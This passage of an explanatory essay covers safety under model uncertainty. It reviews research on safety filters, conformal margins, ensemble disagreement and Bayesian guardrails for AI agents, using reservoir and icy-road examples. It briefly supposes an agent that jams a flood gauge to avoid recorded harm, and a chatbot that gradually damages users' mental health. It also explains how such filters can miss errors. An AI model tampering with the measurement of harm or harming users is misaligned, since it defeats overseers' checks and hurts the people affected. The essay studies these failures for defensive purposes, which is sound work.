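The results depended on the length of the trial. In the original 100-year trials, three versions of the rule left the median stock at 72, 66 and 60 per cent of capacity. When Aldrin and colleagues extended the simulations to 300 years, the figures were 76, 74 and 73 per cent. Most of the difference between the versions at 100 years was temporary, because the whale population grows so slowly. Under a different limit, a rule might have passed for 100 years and failed later.

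The trials assume that people kill exactly as many whales as the rule permits, but whales also die in fishing nets and collisions with ships. In a 1998 resolution, the IWC agreed that the calculated limit represents the total allowable removals, and recalled an earlier agreement to take account of all known deaths caused by people. Without that accounting, a rule could pass every simulation while the real stock lost more whales than in any of them.

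The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) has adopted the approach too, establishing a procedure for bluefin tuna in 2022. ICCAT (2022) acknowledged that it had often struggled to decide the total catch and that poor data had made it hard for scientists to give robust advice. Under a proposal for North Atlantic swordfish (ICCAT, 2024), the commission would have to adopt the catch that the tested rule produces unless its scientists identify "exceptional circumstances". This exception seems sensible, since the sea may stop resembling any of the simulations used to test the rule. A companion ICCAT text gives the rule's first result as 14,769 tonnes a year for 2025 to 2027.

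### One climate plan for 600 possible worlds

Climate policy has to begin before scientists know exactly how the Earth will respond. In *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks*, Gasser, Rezai and colleagues (2026) looked for plans that would meet a target across many possible responses. They joined a simple model of the world economy to a simple model of the climate and carbon cycle. They then drew 600 equally probable sets of parameters, using observations and the results of more complex models to set the range.

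Studies usually find a separate best plan for each possible world and report the spread. Each plan is best for somebody who already knows which world they live in. Gasser and colleagues instead required one plan for all 600 worlds and set the share of worlds in which it had to meet the target. At 95 per cent confidence, the plan may miss the target in up to 30 of them.

| Target and type of plan | Median peak warming | Net-zero CO₂ | Carbon price in 2030, per tonne |
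|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C, separate plans (median) | 2.0 °C | 2114 | $104 |
| 2 °C, one plan, 50% confidence | 2.0 °C | 2111 | $112 |
| 2 °C, one plan, 95% confidence | 1.6 °C | 2059 | $241 |
| 1.5 °C, separate plans (median) | 1.5 °C | 2117 | $241 |
| 1.5 °C, one plan, 50% confidence | 1.5 °C | 2082 | $395 |
| 1.5 °C, one plan, 95% confidence | no plan found | – | – |

The plan's target is a median peak of 1.6 °C, so that warming stays below 2 °C in 95 per cent of the worlds. The 0.4 °C gap is a safety margin whose size depends on the spread of the models. Under the shared plans, carbon dioxide removal also continues after temperatures peak in the typical world, because in some worlds warming is slower and the peak comes later.

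Greater uncertainty did not always make a shared plan much more expensive. A shared plan to keep permafrost carbon loss below 30 per cent, with 66 per cent confidence, had a 2030 carbon price 138 per cent higher than the separate plans. For a limit on the speed of sea-level rise, the increase was small, although that speed is also very uncertain. Gasser and colleagues explain that the speed can fall again, which leaves more ways to meet the target.

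The failure to find a plan for 1.5 °C at 95 per cent confidence resembles the reservoir example with A, B and C. The failure also depends on the economic model, which limits how fast emissions can fall and allows net removal of carbon dioxide only from 2045. Gasser and colleagues call these assumptions simplistic and say the result depends strongly on them. A faster way to cut emissions would add a new physical option, as raising the dam would for the reservoir.

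The 600 worlds are versions of one climate model with different parameters, so they test a plan more thoroughly against uncertain parameter values than against missing mechanisms. Gasser and colleagues say more precautions would be required if they accounted for structural uncertainty or further tipping elements (parts of the Earth system that could change abruptly). They also assume that nobody learns more about the climate while the plan is under way. They expect that, with learning, the best path would move gradually from the shared plan towards the separate ones.

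### What agreement between models proves

If a plan fails under one credible model, the operator has a specific danger to investigate. How much a pass under ten models proves depends on whether the models' errors are independent.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a plan is unsafe. Each model always passes a safe plan, but has a 20 per cent chance of passing an unsafe one. After one pass, the chance that the plan is unsafe falls to 2.2 per cent. After ten independent passes, it falls to about one in 90 million. But if all ten models always make the same mistakes, the other nine passes add no information and the chance stays at 2.2 per cent.

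Partly shared errors also limit how much assurance extra models can give. Suppose that when a plan is unsafe, there is a 5 per cent chance that every model misses the reason. A plan that passes ten models then still has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being unsafe, and checking it against a thousand more would hardly reduce that chance.

A similar limit applies to averaging estimates. If n estimates are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is as accurate as that of

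n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.9 they are worth 1.1.

The reservoir operator could easily assemble ten such models by having ten statisticians each fit a different curve to the same records of rain-only floods. The models would give different results for very large surges, but none would include snowmelt. The 145 tsunami simulations for Fukushima Daiichi had the same weakness, since they all left out the stretch of trench opposite the plant. Before counting how many models a plan passes, it is worth asking which data and assumptions the models share, and whether any includes a mechanism that the others leave out.

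AI engineers often train several neural networks to make the same prediction, treating agreement as a sign of reliability and disagreement as a warning that the situation is unfamiliar. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this method on a widely used type of world model that compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. They trained five networks to predict the next internal state in four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. They then had the world model predict 50 steps ahead, ran the same actions in the simulator, and compared the predicted body positions with the actual ones.

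The position errors grew as the predictions went further ahead, but the disagreement between the networks did not. It stayed low in familiar situations. In unfamiliar ones it started high and soon fell to the same low level, even as the errors increased. The world model also consistently predicted more reward than the actions earned in the simulator. Its predictions were much more accurate when it received a new image at every step.

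Berger and colleagues think the predictions drift towards internal states that were common in training, where the five networks agree because they have all seen many examples. The predicted body then moves in a familiar way while the simulated one does something else. They base this on inspecting plots of the predicted paths, and present it as an observation rather than a firm conclusion. They suspect that a better measure of disagreement would not be enough and that the world model itself may have to change. They did not test whether any limit was broken, but a planner that relied on agreement would get little warning on long predictions, where the errors were largest.

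## Filters that veto actions when the world model errs

A filter checks actions while the system is running, whereas engineers can test a plan on rival models before anyone carries it out. One component pursues the objective and proposes an action. If that action would risk breaking the hard limit, the filter substitutes a safer one. The filter checks only the actions, so the proposals can come from a neural network that nobody fully understands.

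Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, describe a filter as a monitor that predicts whether an action will lead to a breach, a fallback policy that supplies a replacement action, and a rule for switching between them. They want such filters for AI agents built on language models. Most safeguards on these agents have no fallback and only block the output, which can itself do harm. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, refusing to act can cause a crash.

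### States with no way out

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s down a narrow lane towards a wall, and braking takes 5 m/s off its speed every second. With speed v and braking rate b, it needs v²/(2b), or 40 m, to stop. When the car is 30 m from the wall, it will crash whatever the driver does, but a filter that checks only for contact would not veto any action because the car hasn't touched anything yet.

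The safe set contains every state from which some policy can keep within the limit forever. For this car, those are the states where the distance to the wall is at least the braking distance, v²/2b. The filter has to keep the car inside this set, so it must brake by the 40 m point, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

If disturbances have no maximum size, it may be impossible to stay within a limit forever. For example, a surge drawn from a bell curve could overflow even an empty reservoir. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires only that some policy can avoid failure for a fixed time with high probability. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides a total permitted risk among the steps. It allows an action only if the risk of ever reaching an unsafe state, assuming the backup policy takes over straight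 afterwards, is within that step's share.

A robot that scuffs a foot may not fall until several steps later, so a filter that looks only one step ahead can miss the danger. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a network to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would avoid failure for a chosen number of steps. Looking further ahead caught more delayed failures, but it made the network harder to train and sometimes overcautious in unfamiliar conditions.

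### Three ways to build a filter

Reachability analysis calculates the safe set directly. Let l(x) be the margin in state x, positive while the limit holds and negative once it is broken. The value function is

V(x) = max over policies of the minimum over time of l(xₜ).

This is the closest the system comes to a breach when it does everything possible to avoid one, and the safe set is where V is zero or more. For the car, V is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, so it is 10 m when the wall is 50 m away. In general, one can calculate V by working backwards with

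V(x) = min{ l(x), max over actions of V(x′) },

where x′ is the next state. If there are disturbances, the calculation assumes the worst one at each step.

The usual method stores V at every point of a grid. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) does this for an encounter between two aircraft, using 81 values for each of three variables, or about 530,000 points. Six variables at the same resolution would need about 280 billion points. For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to approximate V. The usual training penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, so the network rates some unsafe states as safe.

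A control barrier function, h(x), is zero or more throughout a set of safe states. The filter accepts an action only if

h(next state) ≥ k h(present state),

where k is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With k at 0.8, a value of 10 may fall to 8 and then to 6.4, but it can never become negative. When a proposed action fails the test, the filter picks the closest action that passes.

This check is quick because it covers only one step, but someone must first find a function h for which some action always passes. Distance to the wall minus braking distance works. Distance alone does not, because a filter that checked every tenth of a second, with k at 0.8, would let the car keep its speed until it was 10 m from the wall, 30 m past the point where it had to start braking.

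A shield uses a finite model that lists the states, the actions and every state that each action could lead to. The safe set is what remains after deleting the forbidden states and then, round by round, deleting any state in which every action might lead to a deleted one, until a round deletes nothing. Suppose a toy car moves along a row of squares towards a wall. Each turn it changes its speed by at most one and then moves that many squares. At speed 4 with fewer than 3 free squares ahead, it crashes on the next move even if it brakes, so the first round deletes those states. For the same speed, the second round deletes the states with 3 or 4 free squares, and the third deletes the one with 5. The car therefore needs at least 6 free squares at speed 4.

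*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a shield that allows an action if every next state it could lead to is in the safe set, and otherwise replaces it. The paper points out that shields usually wait until the last moment to intervene, which can make a system oscillate at the edge of the safe set or get stuck there. Its shield simulates the safe actions several steps ahead to find which will also lead to the goal.

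### A wrong model gives a wrong filter

All three methods depend on a world model. Suppose the road is icy and the brakes take off only 2.5 m/s every second. The car now needs 80 m to stop, but the filter still assumes 40 m. At 60 m from the wall, the filter calculates a value of +20 m when the true value is −20 m. It brakes at 40 m, two seconds too late, and the car hits the wall at about 14 m/s.

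A proof that the filter never lets the car leave the safe set would hold only for a dry road. Jin and colleagues' proof likewise assumes that the safety model contains exactly the transitions that can happen. Goodall and Belardinelli guarantee safety from the start of training if the transition probabilities are known, but they give only a statistical guarantee if the system has to estimate them.

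In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that accurate predictions alone do not show that a system is safe. In the icy-road example, a model that assumes a dry road predicts the car's position perfectly while the car holds its speed, because grip matters only once the car brakes. A planner optimising for a quick arrival will also brake as late as the filter allows, which is when the model's error does harm.

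### Margins for a known amount of error

If somebody knows how wrong the model can be, the filter can allow for it. The barrier condition needs one extra term, c:

h(predicted next state) − c ≥ k h(present state).

If the real value of h is never more than c below the predicted one, then the real value is at least the left-hand side, so the original condition holds in the real world. For example, if h is now 10, k is 0.8 and c is 1, the predicted value must be at least 9 to guarantee that the real one is at least 8.

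Givens and colleagues build a similar margin, ε, into a value function learned by a neural network. They prove that the exact solution of their equation never rates an unsafe state as safe, even if the model is wrong by up to ε about how fast the value can change. The margin may also make the value too low by up to ε times the time remaining, so the filter rules out some safe states. Because the network only approximates the exact solution, they also tested it on the two simulated aircraft, with one trying to hit the other. Every run began in a state from which escape was possible.

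| Pursuer's strategy and description of the encounter | Collisions without a filter | With an ordinary learned filter | With a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns towards the target, 3 variables | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Turns towards the target, 6 variables | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Learned strategy, 3 variables | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Learned strategy, 6 variables | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |

Givens and colleagues then made the pursuer faster and its target slower than the model assumed. They compared filters trained with margins of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Each filter's collision rate stayed the same until the speed error was about as large as its margin (2 per cent for a margin of 0.02), and then rose. The larger margins also made the learned boundary of the safe set less accurate.

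*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports a test in which friction was 30 per cent lower than in training. The planner was unsafe on 7 of 16 test layouts without a barrier filter and on 1 with it. With so few layouts, this is suggestive rather than strong evidence that the filter withstood the model error better than the planner did (p = 0.07).

Usually nobody knows how large the margin c has to be. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) starts with a cautious margin that is assumed to be safe and uses data from operation to test smaller ones. Each smaller margin has a score that starts at 1. In the paper's example, the score rises by 5 per cent after each step where the error stays within the margin and falls by 45 per cent after each step where it doesn't.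 The margin qualifies when its score reaches 20, which happens after 62 steps if the error stays within the margin every time. A margin that errors exceed at least 10 per cent of the time has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever qualifying.

Qualifying shows only that the margin was adequate at some time in the past, so the method also requires a known limit on how quickly the risk can rise. Very low risks are hard to reach this way. In their maze experiments, Trakas and colleagues permitted a 30 per cent risk of violating the barrier condition at each step, which allows a 97 per cent chance of at least one violation over ten steps. A margin would have to go close to a million steps without a failure before their bound on the risk of leaving the safe set over a thousand steps fell to 1 per cent.

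*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) bases the filter's margin on the learned model's estimate of its uncertainty. If no action passes the test, the filter relaxes it at a heavy penalty. This kind of margin protects the system only if the estimate grows when the model is wrong.

### Learning from prediction errors

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, base the margin on mistakes the model has already made. Their world model, like the one in *Biased Dreams*, predicts its next compressed internal state, ẑ. When the next image arrives, an encoder infers the actual internal state, z, from it. The prediction error, e, is the distance between ẑ and z. At each step the filter does the following.

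1. It records a miss if the error eₜ is larger than the current radius qₜ. Then missₜ is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
2. It updates a running miss allowance: αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − missₜ), where α is the target miss rate and η controls the speed of adjustment.
3. It sets the new radius qₜ₊₁ so that a share of about 1 − αₜ₊₁ of past errors fall within it, but never lets the radius exceed a maximum, q_max.
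4. It predicts the next state for the proposed action and searches within the radius around that state for the lowest safety value.
5. If this value is no higher than a threshold, it uses the fallback policy.

The update rule is called adaptive conformal inference. Cao and Bansal set α to 0.2 and η to 0.05 in their robot-arm experiments, so each miss lowers the allowance by 0.04 and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. Five misses in a row at the start would reduce the allowance from 0.2 to zero and raise the radius to its maximum. The radius also starts at its maximum, because the filter has no errors to learn from yet.

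They compared their filter with three earlier ones. LatentSafe uses the learned safety value unchanged. UNISafe treats a state as unsafe if an ensemble of networks gives conflicting predictions about it. ACoFi, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), adjusts the threshold when the learned safety value differs from its training target.

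In the first test, Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that increased the car's speed by half. When the car entered the zone, the ensemble's disagreement barely changed, because networks trained on the same data can share the same mistake. It stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car hit an obstacle. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps because both numbers it compares came from the same wrong model, and that car crashed too. The prediction error, however, rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, so Cao and Bansal's filter widened its radius and steered away in time. This test illustrates how the filters behave but doesn't measure how often they fail.

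### The robot-arm experiments

In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 3,000 runs, of which 1,286 had ended in failure. They first tested the filters with only the model's natural errors. Their filter had the fewest failures and completed the task about as often as the others.

Cao and Bansal then made the model worse, by doubling or halving the time step it assumed or by feeding it images up to four steps old. Their filter still completed the task most often, with far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled before finishing the task. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more runs unfinished than before, because it could pull the arm back from danger but the original controller had not been trained to resume from there.

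In the hardware experiments, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. A throw failed if the tomato landed outside the bin. For each of three conditions, Cao and Bansal replayed 20 recorded movements that had succeeded and 20 that had failed. They did this with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

In familiar conditions, every filter rescued many of the throws that would otherwise have failed. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while Cao and Bansal's new filter and UNISafe prevented many. When the world model received images ten steps, or about two thirds of a second, late, the best of the other filters rescued 50 per cent fewer throws than the new one. Cao and Bansal suspect that old images still look familiar to the ensemble, so UNISafe responds too weakly.

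These results are good evidence that prediction errors can reveal faults that disagreement misses. But each condition had only 20 failed throws, all from one task. The arm was also replaying fixed movements, so UNISafe couldn't stall as it had in the simulation. Cao and Bansal's filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but within the 67 or so that the arm allows.

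### What the theorem covers

Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. It assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the runs used to choose q_max, which means roughly that the new run could have been any one of them. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is then at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + η) / (Tη),

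where T is the number of steps, and α_cal and α_traj are tolerances used in choosing q_max.

With the settings for the simulated arm, the theorem limits the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius to 30 per cent plus 17/T, where T is the number of steps. This limit holds with 95 per cent probability, and for a run of 100 steps it is 47 per cent. With the hardware settings, the limit for a ten-second run of 150 steps is 56 per cent and holds with only 75 per cent probability. The theorem therefore allows the error to exceed the radius on more than half the steps of the hardware run, and these could include the steps just before an accident.

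The theorem is also about the number of prediction errors, not the number of breaches. Cao and Bansal say that their method reacts to errors and provides no formal safety guarantee. They add that exchangeability can fail if the filter's recovery actions are missing from the runs used to choose q_max. Huriot and colleagues call ACoFi's guarantee soft, and Trakas and colleagues object that guarantees of this type hold only on average over time.

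Another weakness is that the radius covers errors in the next state but not in that state's safety value, which the filter still gets from the original world model. On the icy road, correcting the car's position by a metre or two wouldn't help much if the value function still assumed a braking distance of 40 m. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) instead computes the value function by assuming the most harmful plausible next state after each action. It proves that the resulting value never overestimates safety if the uncertainty set contains the real dynamics.

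### Should the system avoid unfamiliar states?

UNISafe tries to keep the system out of unfamiliar situations, which is an advantage when the first mistake could be fatal. A filter that reacts only to prediction errors can't detect that the model is wrong in an unfamiliar situation until the system is already in it.

A filter may classify almost every state as unfamiliar. In the arm simulation, UNISafe kept classifying states as unfamiliar and handing control to its safety policy, which often could not get the arm back to a familiar state. Cao and Bansal think this happened because the arm's task was much more complex than the car's, so the networks disagreed more often. The method therefore intervened too often beside the vase, although it had intervened too little in the slippery zone.

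Eisele and colleagues make this caution temporary. Their filter keeps the system away from both failures and states where an ensemble of networks disagrees. As the system collects data inside the permitted region and retrains the model, the networks agree over a larger region and the filter can allow more. On two simulated tasks, balancing a pole and walking, the method cut failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established methods. They acknowledge that the filter is safe in the real environment only if the model is accurate throughout the region it treats as certain. If the networks agree on a wrong prediction, as they did in the slippery zone, the filter permits the dangerous states.

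A designer could combine the two approaches by avoiding states where the networks disagree and widening the margin whenever a prediction fails. The combined filter would still miss an error that causes neither disagreement nor a failed prediction until it is too late to prevent harm.

### A safe fallback and enough warning

Vetoing an action helps only if the replacement is safe. Jin and colleagues assume somebody supplies a safe fallback controller, and Trakas and colleagues assume a starting margin that always leaves a safe action available. Cao and Bansal's fallback policy learns to avoid failure inside the same world model whose errors the filter is supposed to guard against, so one error could affect both the filter and the fallback. An emergency brake that worked without the model would be more reliable, as long as stopping was safe.

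The warning also has to come before the system leaves the safe set. The slippery zone was a favourable case, because the car sped up immediately and the error was visible while there was still room to turn. On the icy road, a car moving at a steady speed produces no prediction error until it brakes. A light test of the brakes at 100 m would reveal the ice in time.

Suppose the reservoir's operator can safely lower the water by 2 m a day. Lowering it from 85.35 m, the level planned for rain alone, to the 77.35 m that snowmelt requires would take four days. A filter that relied on errors in the surge forecast would detect the snowmelt only when the flood arrived, whereas snow gauges in the hills might give several days' notice. With only two days' notice, the operator would have to release water twice as fast, which might flood the town anyway.

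## Learning which model is right without breaching the limit

Evidence may eventually show whether model A (rain only) or model B (rain with snowmelt) is right, but the operator has to set a water level in the meantime. They can give each model a probability and revise it as data arrive. They then have to decide what to do about a model that is improbable but would mean a flood if true.

### Averaging over the models

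Bayes' rule tells the operator how to revise the probabilities. They multiply each model's probability by the probability of the new data under that model, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The revised figures are posterior probabilities, or weights. The simplest way to use them is to average the risk. If w is the weight on B, and P_A(x) and P_B(x) are the chances of overflow at level x under each model, the limit becomes

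(1 − w) P_A(x) + w P_B(x) ≤ 1%.

| Weight on B | Highest level | Overflow under A | Overflow under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.4 m | practically never | 10% |
| 5% | 80.3 m | practically never | 20% |
| 2% | 82.0 m | 0.003% | 50% |
| 1% | 84.1 m | 0.15% | 85% |
| 0.5% | 84.9 m | 0.5% | 93% |

The average is always at least w P_B(x), where w is the weight on B, so a cap of 1 per cent limits the risk under B to 1 per cent divided by w. When w is 5 per cent, that limit is 20 per cent. When w is below the 1 per cent cap, the cap does not limit the risk under B, because even a flood that is certain under B would add less than 1 per cent to the average.

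If the weights are right, the average overflow rate is right too. Someone who ran a thousand unrelated reservoirs at 84.9 m, with B true at five of them, would see about ten overflows in a thousand floods, as planned. But nearly half of these would be at the five reservoirs with snow, where an overflow was almost certain.

### Keeping every plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious rule for a guardrail, a filter that rejects an AI agent's action if the probability of harm is too high.

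1. Rank the theories by their posterior weight.
2. Keep a theory if it holds at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it.
3. Calculate the probability of harm from the proposed action under each theory kept.
4. Reject the action if the highest of these probabilities exceeds the tolerance.

With α at 0.001, B stays in the set whether its weight is 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent, so the highest permitted level is 77.35 m. If B's weight falls below 0.1 per cent, the operator drops B and that limit returns to 85.35 m. This resembles worst-case planning over a set of models, except that the evidence determines which models are in the set.

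Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the harm that this rule can overlook. Suppose that

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

where the prior probability is the one it had before any data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is never higher than the highest one among the theories kept. This covers every action at every step. If B is true and started at 5 per cent, setting α to 0.001 gives a guarantee of about 98 per cent. If B started at 0.5 per cent, the guarantee is only about 80 per cent.

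The proof depends on how far the weight of the true theory can fall. If the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its weight (1 divided by the weight) never rises on average. For example, suppose a coin is fair, but a rival theory gives heads a 90 per cent chance, and both theories start with a weight of one half, so the inverse is 2. Heads lowers the true theory's weight to 0.357, which makes the inverse 2.8, and tails raises the weight to 0.833, which makes it 1.2. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average is still 2.

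A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value. (If the chance were higher, a gambler could make money on average by buying it and selling once it had gone up tenfold.) Applied to the inverse of the true theory's weight, this means the weight has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever falling to a tenth of its prior and, in general, at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. So if α is smaller than δ times the prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set, and the highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set is at least the true one.

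The operator doesn't know the prior probability of the true theory, because they don't know which theory is true. A very small α is the safe choice, but it keeps more of the alarming theories in the set. With α at 0.001, the earlier model with an average surge of 40 m would stay in the set at a weight of 0.2 per cent, and the operator would have to lower the water to 55.35 m. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution among their open problems, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

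They also give a rule for data that are independent draws from one fixed process. It multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm under that theory, picks the theory with the largest product, and rejects the action if harm is too probable under the chosen theory. After enough data, this rule never understates the true risk, but the proof doesn't establish how much is enough. Before then it can give strange results. With a weight of 0.5 per cent on B, it rejects 84 m but allows 85.35 m. At 84 m, B has the larger product, and the risk under B is 84 per cent. At 85.35 m, the risk under A has grown enough to give A the larger product, but it is still within the limit, at exactly 1 per cent.

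The cautious set can also help when an agent might tamper with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts whether the town floods and another predicts whether the gauge records a flood. The two agree as long as the gauge works, so ordinary data cannot separate them. An agent that planned on the second theory could jam the gauge instead of preventing floods. With a small enough α, both theories probably stay in the set until the gauge first fails. If jamming the gauge counts as harm under the theory about real floods, the guardrail can reject the first attempt.

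### An experiment with an exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has some combination of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent can see the features but not the list, so it starts with 1,024 equally probable theories about which features pay and updates their probabilities after every pull.

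If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set this threshold at about the expected reward of the best arm, so the arms with the highest expected rewards are the most dangerous. An episode also ends after 25 pulls or if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for various tolerances.

| Guardrail | Risk used for the decision | Result |
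|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | Risk under the true theory | Almost no explosions at low tolerances |
| Averaging | Average risk over all theories | No explosions at low tolerances, frequent ones at higher tolerances; generally less reward than cheating |
| Cautious set, α near 0 | Highest risk in a large set | Rejected almost every arm; few explosions, little reward |
| Cautious set, α near 1 | Highest risk in a small set | Rejected few arms; frequent explosions |
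| Rule for independent data | Risk under the theory with the largest product | About as cautious as the set with α near 0 |

Raising α increased the reward up to a point. At a tolerance of 10 per cent, very high values of α started to reduce it, because the machine exploded before the agent could earn much. Even the cheating guardrail had many explosions at that tolerance, since a 10 per cent risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion overall.

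With intermediate values of α, the cautious set did about as well as averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. This is weak evidence against the cautious set, because the experiment favoured averaging. The researchers drew the hidden list from the agent's prior, so the average risk was correct over many episodes. The cautious set should have more of an advantage when the prior gives the truth too little weight, which the experiment didn't test.

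The intermediate settings of α also had no guarantee. Each theory's prior is 1 in 1,024, so a 90 per cent guarantee requires α to be below about 0.0001, which is probably cautious enough to reject most arms. In practice the guardrail overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem required. But when α was large, it did so mainly for the safer arms, and it usually underestimated the risk of arms with a 50 per cent chance of exploding.

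### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A guardrail that rejects everything unfamiliar leaves the agent with little it can do. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, let the agent hand unfamiliar decisions to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. Their agent has no separate hard limit. It takes its most probable world models until their combined weight exceeds a share β of the total, for example 95 per cent. It then looks for the plan with the highest expected reward under the worst of these models.

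Before acting, the agent picks one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn. It asks the mentor to act if this reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive amount, or if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

The main safety theorem shows that the agent probably won't be the one to cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody has described the event or told the agent that it is bad. The theorem applies if a program can recognise the event within the computing limits assumed for the world models. Suppose the event is a flood in the town. The agent's models include the true one and a copy of it in which all reward stops forever once the town floods. Until there is a flood, the two models give the same probabilities for everything the agent observes, so no evidence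 can reduce the copy's weight relative to the true model's. If β is close enough to 1, the copy stays among the models that the agent considers. Any action that floods the town then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

The chance that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior weight of the copy. If that weight is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. The theorem also assumes that the true model is among those the agent started with and that real rewards are always above zero. It covers only the event's first occurrence, and it doesn't rule out the mentor flooding the town.

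The same argument applies to harmless events. In another copy of the true model, all reward stops if the water ever stands at 79 m, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would not try that level before the mentor did. Cohen and Hutter prove that as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action the mentor would never take.

The agent can still do better than the mentor by choosing among the mentor's actions. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns one half, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter don't say how long this takes, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple classes of model. At a real dam, the rule would probably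 be that a controller may optimise within the range of levels that experienced operators have used, but must ask before leaving it.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A guardrail that relies on a neural network to estimate harm could also fail because the network might have learned to understate that harm. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a way of training a predictor that makes this unlikely. The training pushes the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior for a fixed body of data. They call the predictor "disinterested" because the training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers.

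Their guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm from releasing an answer with the odds from withholding it. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds by at least a set amount. At a setting of 0.69, the threshold is roughly a doubling of the odds. The guardrail would block an answer that raised the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, but release one that raised it from 20 to 30 per cent. This limits how much each answer adds to the risk, but a hard limit would also need a cap on the total risk.

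A similar rule could control water levels, with a safe default in place of withholding an answer. Suppose B has a weight of 0.5 per cent and the default is 77.35 m. Raising the water to 84.9 m would multiply the average odds of a flood by about 200, so the rule would block it, although a cap of 1 per cent on the average would not. But if the default is the present level, the operator could reach 84.9 m in eight steps that each less than double the odds. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the risks of releasing individually acceptable answers can add up. They require a separate check, or an assumption, that the total risk over the whole period of use stays within a second threshold.

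Their theorem is about how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose guarded use would exceed that second threshold. It groups predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior, and states that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is a million, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a thousand. Nobody can calculate either number directly in practice, so the result depends on arguments that both are small.

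The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which it can do only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of them. If each error had an independent chance of 1 per cent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power −20,000. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors might not be independent, because one shared fault, such as a tendency to underrate slow harms, could cause thousands of them together.

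The argument for a small C is that no training signal favours dangerous predictors, because training doesn't depend on the consequences of using them. This seems a good reason to expect C to be smaller than in a system trained on outcomes, but it doesn't give a figure. The paper reports no experiment, but it suggests searching for dangerous predictors with similar losses. Such a search could prove that R is too large, but not that it is small.

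The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes due to lack of data, such as giving B too little weight because all the records come from years without late snow.

### Evidence from ordinary years

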